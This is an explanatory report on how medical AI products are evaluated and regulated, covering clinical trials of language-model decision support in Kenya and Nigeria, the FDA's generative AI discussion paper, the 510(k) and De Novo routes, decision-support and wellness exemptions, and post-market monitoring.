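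No company can test every request a user might make. Someone having a heart attack might complain of chest pain, indigestion or a sore jaw, and might mention it in the first message or the twentieth, so a good result on one version of the conversation is only partial evidence about the others.

Products built on large language models perform many different tasks, which makes average scores misleading. If 20 of 1,000 test questions are about drug doses for children, a product that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right still scores 98%.

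Answers to the same question vary between runs because the model usually chooses each word partly at random. If a product gives unsafe advice on one run in 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make the answers more uniform, but the model may still give the same wrong answer each time.

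Many makers also rent the underlying model from another company. If the supplier replaces it, the maker's accuracy study no longer describes the current product. A maker can negotiate for a fixed version and notice of changes, and can rerun a standard set of tests to detect unannounced changes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes the firm's 2024 proposal to run such tests every night.

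Another way to make testing manageable is to give the model less to do. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions. The maker can check the protocol as it would any other software, but it still has to show that the model correctly passes on what the patient said. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, though it and Innolitics may differ only over what counts as a generative AI device.

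### AI Consult in Kenya

Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool for them called AI Consult. It sends what a clinical officer enters in the patient's record, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model. The model checks this information and returns a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. The clinical officer gets this advice automatically and is free to ignore it.

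Korom and colleagues evaluated an almost identical version in *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (2025), a quality-improvement study of nearly 40,000 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Reviewers identified the errors from patient records, so they could judge only what the clinical officers had written down.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then published a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in June 2026. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, randomising officers instead of patients to reduce contamination. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 of them in the analysis.

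The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians, also unaware of the group, then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

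Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
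|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

The raw rates slightly favour ordinary care, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is more trustworthy, and it favoured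 the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the result still needs confirmation because adjustment changed its direction.

### What the Kenyan trial could have missed

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that staff can ignore. Their best estimate of the effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, roughly a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. With the clustering they assumed, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting such a fall. An 80% chance would have required about 16,000 patients per group instead of about 4,700.

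The researchers calculate that the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely, but that depends on what counts as large, since a fall of a third, or about seven fewer failures per 1,000, is well within the range. The trial was imprecise because they planned for a very large effect. They attribute the imprecision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2%, as they had expected.

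The result is compatible with the earlier study of errors. If half of all treatment failures come from clinicians' errors and the tool prevents 16% of those errors, failures would fall by 8%, from 20 to about 18 per 1,000 patients. Detecting a change that small would take more than 100,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering.

Clinical officers also left much of the advice unused. Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 92% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinical officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of the visits.

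This makes it doubtful that a better model alone would improve the result. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, which was more than a year old when the results appeared. Newer models probably do reason better, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but that will help only a little if staff don't act on advice that is already sound.

The review of red signals is an incomplete safety test because it covers only visits in which the tool showed red. If AI Consult showed green for a child with meningitis, the review would not include that visit. The trial is also weak evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. But the researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000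 patients.

Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while the language model cost about 4 cents. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. Penda may still have a reasonable financial case for using AI Consult before anyone shows that it improves health. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the company.

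### Four ways of judging the same care plans

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design that can distinguish better notes from better care. The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with community health workers, who provide basic care and have less training than doctors.

A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later the doctor graded both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Three academic physicians graded the plans for some patients from the written notes,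 without having met the patients.

The health workers changed their diagnosis in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%, and they overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. The methods of judging those changes gave different results.

| Method | Result with the language model |
|---|---|
| Academic physicians read the notes | Plans rated better |
| Doctors graded plans for patients they had examined | Little or no improvement |
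| Researchers compared the plans with the doctors' own | No closer match |
| Laboratory tests | Fewer needless malaria tests, more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, no significant rise in cases found |

The academic physicians and the language model could judge only whether a plan fitted the facts in the note. If a health worker missed a patient's stiff neck, the doctor who examined the patient could still find it, but the model and the physicians could not. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors', so missing information isn't the whole explanation.

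The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Clinicians in Kano therefore provided little protection against bad advice, while clinical officers in Kenya often did not follow advice that reviewers considered sound.

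The Nigerian study has several limits. It involved 21 health workers and 660 visits, but because of a software fault, the grading by the clinic's doctors was properly randomised for only 491 visits. In 77% of cases the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a doctor, so many of the cases were harder than those the tool is likely to handle. Nobody received treatment based on the health workers' plans, so the study has no patient outcomes. The revised plan always came second, which gave the health worker a chance to think again and should have favoured the tool, but the doctors who had seen the patients still found little improvement.

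In both Kenya and Nigeria, ratings of written notes improved, but measures closer to the patient didn't clearly improve. Language models are very good at producing complete, consistent text, so evaluations of their text are the most likely to overstate their abilities. Hospitals should therefore treat a study that only reviews notes as weak evidence of clinical benefit.

### Tools that write the notes

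Note quality is a proper endpoint for a tool that writes clinical notes. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot randomised trial in Japan, by Takayama and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians wrote notes with or without a language model. The trial measured time and quality. Notes written with the model were better in every area of quality assessed, and were as accurate and as efficient to produce as those written without it.

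Neither endpoint shows whether patients do better, and that may be acceptable for most buyers. A hospital that buys a note-writing tool to save its doctors' time needs evidence that the tool saves time and doesn't make care less safe.

Safety is harder to test than time saved. A reviewer who reads only the finished note can't recognise an invented symptom that fits the rest of it, so someone has to compare the note with a recording of the consultation. If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, reviewers must check about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A pilot trial can measure minutes saved, but it will usually be far too small to find such rare errors.

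### Simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on the same kinds of simulated case. MAI-DxO is an AI system that asks questions and orders tests to reach a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

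These large differences are good evidence that the system reasons well about a diagnosis when it can get the facts by asking. The format is also more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, since the system has to decide what to ask. But the physicians' scores suggest that the simulation differed from ordinary work. If doctors misdiagnosed more than half of typical emergency patients, hospitals would surely have noticed. The scoring may have been strict, or the physicians may have lacked information they normally rely on, such as how the patient looks.

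In a simulation, the facts of the case are already on file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or leave before the test result arrives. The simulation study therefore can't show how well MAI-DxO would collect information in a clinic, how doctors would respond to its suggestions, or whether patients would recover sooner. Abaluck and colleagues note that language models had already matched general physicians on written tests and simulated encounters before the study in Kano, where the benefit mostly disappeared. MAI-DxO is a different and probably much stronger system, so it may do better in a clinic, but a trial in live care would have to show that.

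### The FDA's proposal for testing generative AI

The FDA set out its ideas for testing such products in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away.

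The paper classifies each function of a product by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting without human direction, with or without a clinician's supervision. Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples.

| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
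|---|---|---|
| Software advises a person | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company can't lower a product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly tells a patient what to do. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information can end in specific instructions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as an error. These rules are sensible, and the last is particularly useful because a test that counted only missed emergencies wouldn't catch that error.

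The amount of evidence required would depend on where a function falls on the two axes. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each position would require, so a company can't yet use it to plan a study.

### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

The proposed evaluation is modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge and skills, and the new doctor then works under supervision. The FDA calls the equivalent stages for software benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

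Benchmarking means testing the product on large sets of questions without involving patients. The paper lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Another area is the variation in answers, which testers would check by repeating the same question, rewording it, changing the order of the information and continuing the conversation for a long time. They would have to test the finished product, because a maker's instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves.

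Benchmarks have well-known weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. If the questions are public, the answers may have been in the model's training data. Older questions may become so easy that every product passes. Benchmark questions may also not resemble real patients' problems. The FDA would expect the people who grade the answers to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. A language model could do the grading if it were equally independent. This would make large tests affordable, but a grader built on similar technology may make the same mistakes as the product, so human experts should check a random sample of its grades.

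For clinical confirmation, the paper describes five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour. The FDA calls a silent run "shadow deployment".

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes information from past patients | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Silent run | The product processes live cases, but its output stays hidden | How clinicians or patients respond |
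| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | The variety of real patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians grade the product's output on real cases | Anything the graders can't see for themselves |
| Prospective study, sometimes randomised | Researchers follow patients whose care involves the product | Rare harms and small benefits |

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers these methods reasonable and notes that makers of other devices already use them. The studies in Africa suggest one improvement, which is that for advice about diagnosis or treatment, the FDA should ask for at least some grading by clinicians who have seen the patients. The quality of clinician adjudication depends heavily on whether the clinicians have examined the patient. In Kano, adjudication from notes and adjudication by the treating doctors gave different answers about the same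 plans. A company free to choose would have good reason to use notes, which are cheaper and would probably give a more favorable result.

The paper also leaves open what a product should be compared with when a question has no single correct answer. It suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. In Kano, the health workers' own plans had substantial deficits, so software could do better than a typical health worker and still give advice that a panel of specialists would reject. That improvement is worthwhile if the patient would otherwise have only the health worker, but it isn't enough in a hospital with specialists on call.

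### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The most contentious question the FDA raises in the paper is "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitor their products more closely after sale (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Monitoring might mean repeating the benchmarks periodically, asking clinicians to review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

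Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the model in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company that has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells these companies help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in a cheaper route to market, but it is right that a single study before launch is a poor guide to a product whose model changes every few months.

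The argument is weaker on what monitoring can measure. None of the proposed methods compares patients with and without the product, so none can show clinical benefit. Clinicians' reviews of outputs may also be too favourable, as reviews of notes seem to have been in Kano. A decline in performance is hard to recognise if nobody measured performance properly at the start.

Studies before sale may also be less of an obstacle than they seem, because a study of a common use can enrol patients quickly. In Kenya, researchers enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks at clinics that already kept electronic records. A startup couldn't easily copy that trial, though, because it had charitable funding and its results took almost another year to appear.

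The exchange also depends on companies doing the monitoring. Lenz says that the FDA's ideas for controls after sale may require new legal powers, and that the agency has offered device makers a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. If the FDA relaxed its demands before it could enforce the monitoring, patients would face more uncertainty without the monitoring meant to protect them.

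Earlier comments from industry make this a realistic concern. When the FDA asked how it should monitor AI devices in general, device companies wanted it to use its existing rules rather than add requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients asked for stronger reporting after sale. Companies can reasonably object to a rule that treats every device alike, but they can't expect less scrutiny before sale in return for monitoring they are free to skip.

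### Competing comments on the evidence

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Some concerned responsibility more than study design. Provider groups, for example, want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

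The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing "competency", out of concern that a general measure of competence would imply human-like ability. The business federation wants companies to test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to refer someone, and to report where the product is unreliable.

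This is a good objection, because a doctor who passes an exam on heart disease can probably also recognise when a question is beyond them, and nobody can assume the same of software. But testing by task also leaves a gap, because users of an open-ended product will ask it to do things that weren't tested. A company that relies on such tests should also have to show that its product declines other requests. The FDA's proposed benchmark for staying in scope would test this, so the two approaches are closer than they appear in the Chamber's comment.

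The Chamber also asks for examples of when a silent run would be enough for the FDA's review. A silent run might be enough for software that drafts a measurement or a summary for a clinician who checks it against the original. It is much less convincing for software that gives advice. In Kenya, for example, a silent run could not have shown how often clinical officers did not follow sound advice.

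Finally, the Chamber argues that the FDA shouldn't assume a product is riskier just because patients use it directly. It gives the example of a tool that prepares information for a future appointment, which is clearly safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The FDA is cautious because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. It can address both points by asking whether a qualified person will check the output before anyone acts on it.

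### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is trying a version of this exchange with real prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

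The pilot is a form of validation during use, and acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes with a skin cream are minor and reversible. On the FDA's axes, the software becomes more independent while the consequences of its mistakes stay low.

If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for acne creams but would be far too high for insulin or blood thinners. A state that wanted to extend the pilot to riskier drugs should therefore require many more reviewed prescriptions at each stage than the current 100 and 500.

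If the physicians review only the information that the software collected, they may miss the same things it missed, such as a rash that isn't acne or a pregnancy it never asked about. Having a second clinician independently examine a random sample of patients, as the doctors did in Kano, would give a better estimate of the error rate.

Even a low error rate would show only that physicians agree with the prescriptions. To find out whether patients do as well with the software as with a doctor, Nolla could randomly assign half of willing patients to the software and the rest to an ordinary appointment, then compare their skin after three months.

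## What evidence do regulators require, and which products escape the requirement?

In the US, the maker of an AI device usually has to show that the device performs about as well as one already on the market, but not that it improves patients' health. Makers can sell many other products, including some software that recommends drugs or diagnoses to doctors, without showing any regulator their evidence. The European Union exempts less software and requires a clinical evaluation of every medical device, but makers can often meet that requirement with accuracy studies.

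### The three US routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple items such as bandages, and class III includes devices that could kill or seriously injure a patient if they failed, such as pacemakers. Most AI software is in class II. A company's route to market depends mainly on the device's class and whether a similar device is already on sale. The counts below come from Lin and colleagues' review of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023.

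| Route | Which devices take it | What the company has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is substantially equivalent to the older one | 668 |
| De Novo | Low-risk or moderate-risk devices of a new kind | The device is itself reasonably safe and effective | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Mostly class III devices | The same, with the most demanding evidence, usually from clinical studies | 3 |

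For a 510(k), the company names an older device, called the predicate, and shows that its own device has the same intended use. The technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the company uses data to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A company that takes the De Novo route has no predicate, so it needs its own evidence that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type and sets "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet. One recent type is software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. The FDA put it in class II in December 2023 and published the final order on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The special controls for this software address risks such as algorithm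 failure and false positives.

Once the FDA has created a device type, competitors can name the first product as their predicate and use the 510(k) route. This is one reason 97% of the devices in Lin's review took that route. It also costs less than running new clinical studies and brings fewer duties to report safety problems and monitor the product than premarket approval. The predicate doesn't have to use AI. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance trace back to devices without AI.

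Devices that take the De Novo route seem to leave a better public record. The FDA's summaries reported a safety assessment for 55% of the De Novo devices, compared with 27% of the 510(k) devices, although there were only 20 De Novo devices.

### How thin evidence passes from one device to the next

Imagine four programs that mark possible tumours on chest X-rays. Each company tests its program on 100 stored X-rays that show a tumour, and names the previous program as its predicate.

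| Program | Predicate | Sensitivity in its own test |
|---|---|---|
| A (2012), hand-written rules | An older program | 90% |
| B (2017), machine learning | A | 87% |
| C (2021), machine learning | B | 84% |
| D (2026), machine learning | C | 81% |

With only 100 tumours in each test, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance, so each company can reasonably argue that its program matches the one before. But if the figures are right, program D misses 19 tumours in 100, whereas program A missed 10. Statisticians call this risk "biocreep" in drug trials.

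Real devices probably don't get steadily worse like this, because newer methods are often better and the FDA's reviewers can object to a falling score. Missing evidence of benefit is a more serious problem, because improving the technology doesn't produce that evidence. If nobody ever tested whether radiologists who used program A diagnosed more patients correctly, showing that B is equivalent to A, and C to B, doesn't establish that either one helps. A hospital that buys D in 2026 is then buying a product that follows three earlier clearances, even though no study has tested whether such software helps.

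Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass along a chain from each predicate device to the devices cleared by comparison with it. A De Novo review interrupts the chain, but only for the first device of each type. Special controls that require good performance testing can help with later devices.

### What FDA review does catch

The 510(k) process is stricter than the term "substantial equivalence" may suggest. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading scans, to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Makers would have assessed each product's risk themselves and decided how to monitor it after sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the FDA refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance,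 the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

Carey describes the FDA's reasoning in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had looked at every 510(k) it cleared over several years for one category of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. Reviewers had put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market. This is good evidence that, at least in this category, reviewers examine the data critically and experienced companies still submit inadequate tests.

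Harrison.ai also argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if an update made the software worse. The FDA replied, correctly, that a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. Missed cases are hard to notice too, since a radiologist who misses the same tumour as the software gets no sign that anything went wrong.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, wrote that the current framework "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In January 2021, the first Trump administration had already proposed ending 510(k) review for some AI software, but the Biden administration dropped the proposal that April for lack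 of scientific support, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

The FDA also sees data that companies don't publish, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight. But hospitals can't consider the unpublished data when they evaluate a product unless the company shares it with them.

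Requiring an outcome trial for every device would be wasteful. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. Testing each in a trial large enough to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% would have required about 5.5 million patients in total. An accuracy study may be enough for software that only measures something. But the 510(k) standard is too weak for ward alerts, because the FDA can clear them without a study of how staff respond.

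### Decision support outside device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

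- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

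Software that lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor to consider can meet all four criteria, but a sepsis alarm does not, because it gives a specific and urgent warning.

The January revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules. The guidance pairs such products with similar ones that the FDA would still regulate.

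| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours from the same information |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
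| Drafts a diagnostic summary from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The new policy is less secure for companies than a legal exemption, because the FDA could reverse it without asking Congress. It is also confusing. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that software still fails the third criterion under the guidance if it provides a specific diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA promises not to enforce the rules for some software that does so. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the agency has softened its position but kept its overall approach.

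Whether software is legally a device depends heavily on urgency and the type of data, and only loosely on how much harm an error could do. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can fall outside device law if the doctor has time to examine the studies behind the ranking, even though a wrong ranking could kill the patient. A program that counts white blood cells on a slide is always a device because it analyses an image.

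Whether software counts as a device also depends on what its maker discloses. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe their data and the results of their validation studies in plain language. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because doctors can't see which information it uses or whether the test data were independent of the training data. If the maker disclosed enough, the same algorithm could fall outside device law, and no regulator would check the disclosure before sale.

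The exemption assumes that clinicians can tell good advice from bad when they have time and can see the reasons for it. The FDA doesn't exempt urgent uses because it accepts that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially in emergencies. But the health workers in Kano were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful recommendations. American doctors have much more training and may do better, but the law doesn't require a maker to show that its users can tell good advice from bad.

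Before 2022, it was less clear that risk scores for urgent conditions counted as medical devices. Guidance issued that year brought tools for predicting sepsis and stroke under FDA oversight, according to Healthcare Dive. Epic had released its sepsis model four years earlier. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan argue that the relaxed rules make independent safety research more urgent.

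### Wellness products and administrative tools

Congress also excluded software for general wellness and for administration. Whether a product counts as either depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that, under the wellness guidance revised in January 2026, wearables that measure blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose trends may count as wellness products if their makers intend them only for wellness. These wearables must also avoid features that suggest a diagnosis, a medical threshold or treatment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

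A watch that shows its wearer how their blood pressure changes with sleep and exercise can probably be sold as a wellness product. If it also warns the wearer that they may have hypertension, it becomes a medical device. The sensor and its errors are the same in both cases, and a worried person may well compare the wellness product's readings with a hypertension chart.

Administrative tools include software that schedules appointments or prepares bills. Makers of software that drafts consultation notes usually classify it as administrative too. If that software suggested a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned, it would be making a recommendation and would have to meet the four criteria for decision support.

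Companies have an incentive to avoid regulation. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) says that some intentionally design tools to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims or presenting them as wellness products. It also says that some makers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation. A narrower definition of a device would lead to fewer abandoned tools, but it would do so by letting more products reach the market untested.

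Models that hospitals develop themselves also often fall outside FDA regulation, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A separate federal rule required developers to publish a schedule for validating and updating their tools, whether or not the FDA regulated them. The article warns that removing this requirement leaves a gap in accountability.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

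Academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) often build models for their own patients and complain that it is unclear which rules apply. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than suppliers of electronic health records for models that do the same job. Ethics boards have borrowed FDA standards to judge the risk of research on AI tools, with inconsistent results.

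Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts told RAPS they support the plan.

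Gottlieb has long wanted narrower device regulation. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* recounts that in April 2024 he and Senator Bill Cassidy asked the FDA to justify its broad reading of the law on decision support. But his proposal for academic centres has merits apart from that position. A hospital that builds a model has the records to test it on its own patients, can run it silently before use, and can see when its accuracy drifts. It also doesn't need evidence that the model works in other hospitals.

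Yet the team that built a model is a poor judge of it, so any such framework should require independent review of the tests. Congress would also have to decide which rules apply when a company starts selling a model that began in a medical centre, as Bayesian Health did with TREWS. Without a clear rule, a startup could develop its product inside a medical centre under the lighter requirements and then present years of use there as validation. A sensible rule would treat a model as a commercial device as soon as another organisation uses it.

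### Updating a cleared model

A 510(k) clearance covers the version the company submitted, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. This rule suits hardware better than software that its maker could improve every month. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept predetermined change control plans, in which a company and the agency agree on future updates in advance.

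A plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and what risks the changes could create. Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays and wants to retrain it every year on new images. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company retrains the model on new X-rays without changing its intended use.
2. It tests the new version on X-rays that it has never used for training.
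3. If sensitivity and specificity both stay above agreed limits, the company releases the update and tells customers what has changed.
4. If either falls below its limit, the old version stays in use.

If the company wanted the software to detect tumours too, it would need a new submission. The Bipartisan Policy Center says that, even with these plans, makers can update models or expand their uses only to a limited extent. The FDA suggested such plans to Harrison.ai as a way to achieve some of its petition's aims.

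The protection depends on the test in step 2. If it includes only 139 patients with fractures, a model whose true sensitivity is 87% has about a one in eight chance of scoring 90% or more. A company that tries many retrained versions on the same patients may find one that passes by luck. A good plan limits the number of attempts or requires new patients each time. Plans are harder to write for a product built on a rented language model, because the company can't specify the supplier's changes in advance.

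### The FDA's request on real-world performance

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Akin's *FDA Continues Focus On AI Fronts, Seeks Public Comment* (2025) lists the topics as performance measures, evaluation methods, sources of data after sale, triggers for a response, how people interact with the software, and other good practices.

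The FDA acknowledged in the request that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in practice. It also warned that accuracy can drift after sale. It nevertheless accepts retrospective tests and benchmarks as evidence for clearance.

The FDA's request created no new duties. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review described the agency's work on monitoring as still preliminary, and that month the FDA (2026) asked about monitoring again in its discussion paper on generative AI. Until the FDA sets requirements, a 510(k) device can stay on the market for years without anyone measuring its accuracy in ordinary use, unless its own clearance requires it. Companies must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed diagnosis rarely leads to a report because staff may never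 connect it with the software. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only 36 of the 691 devices they studied.

### The European Union

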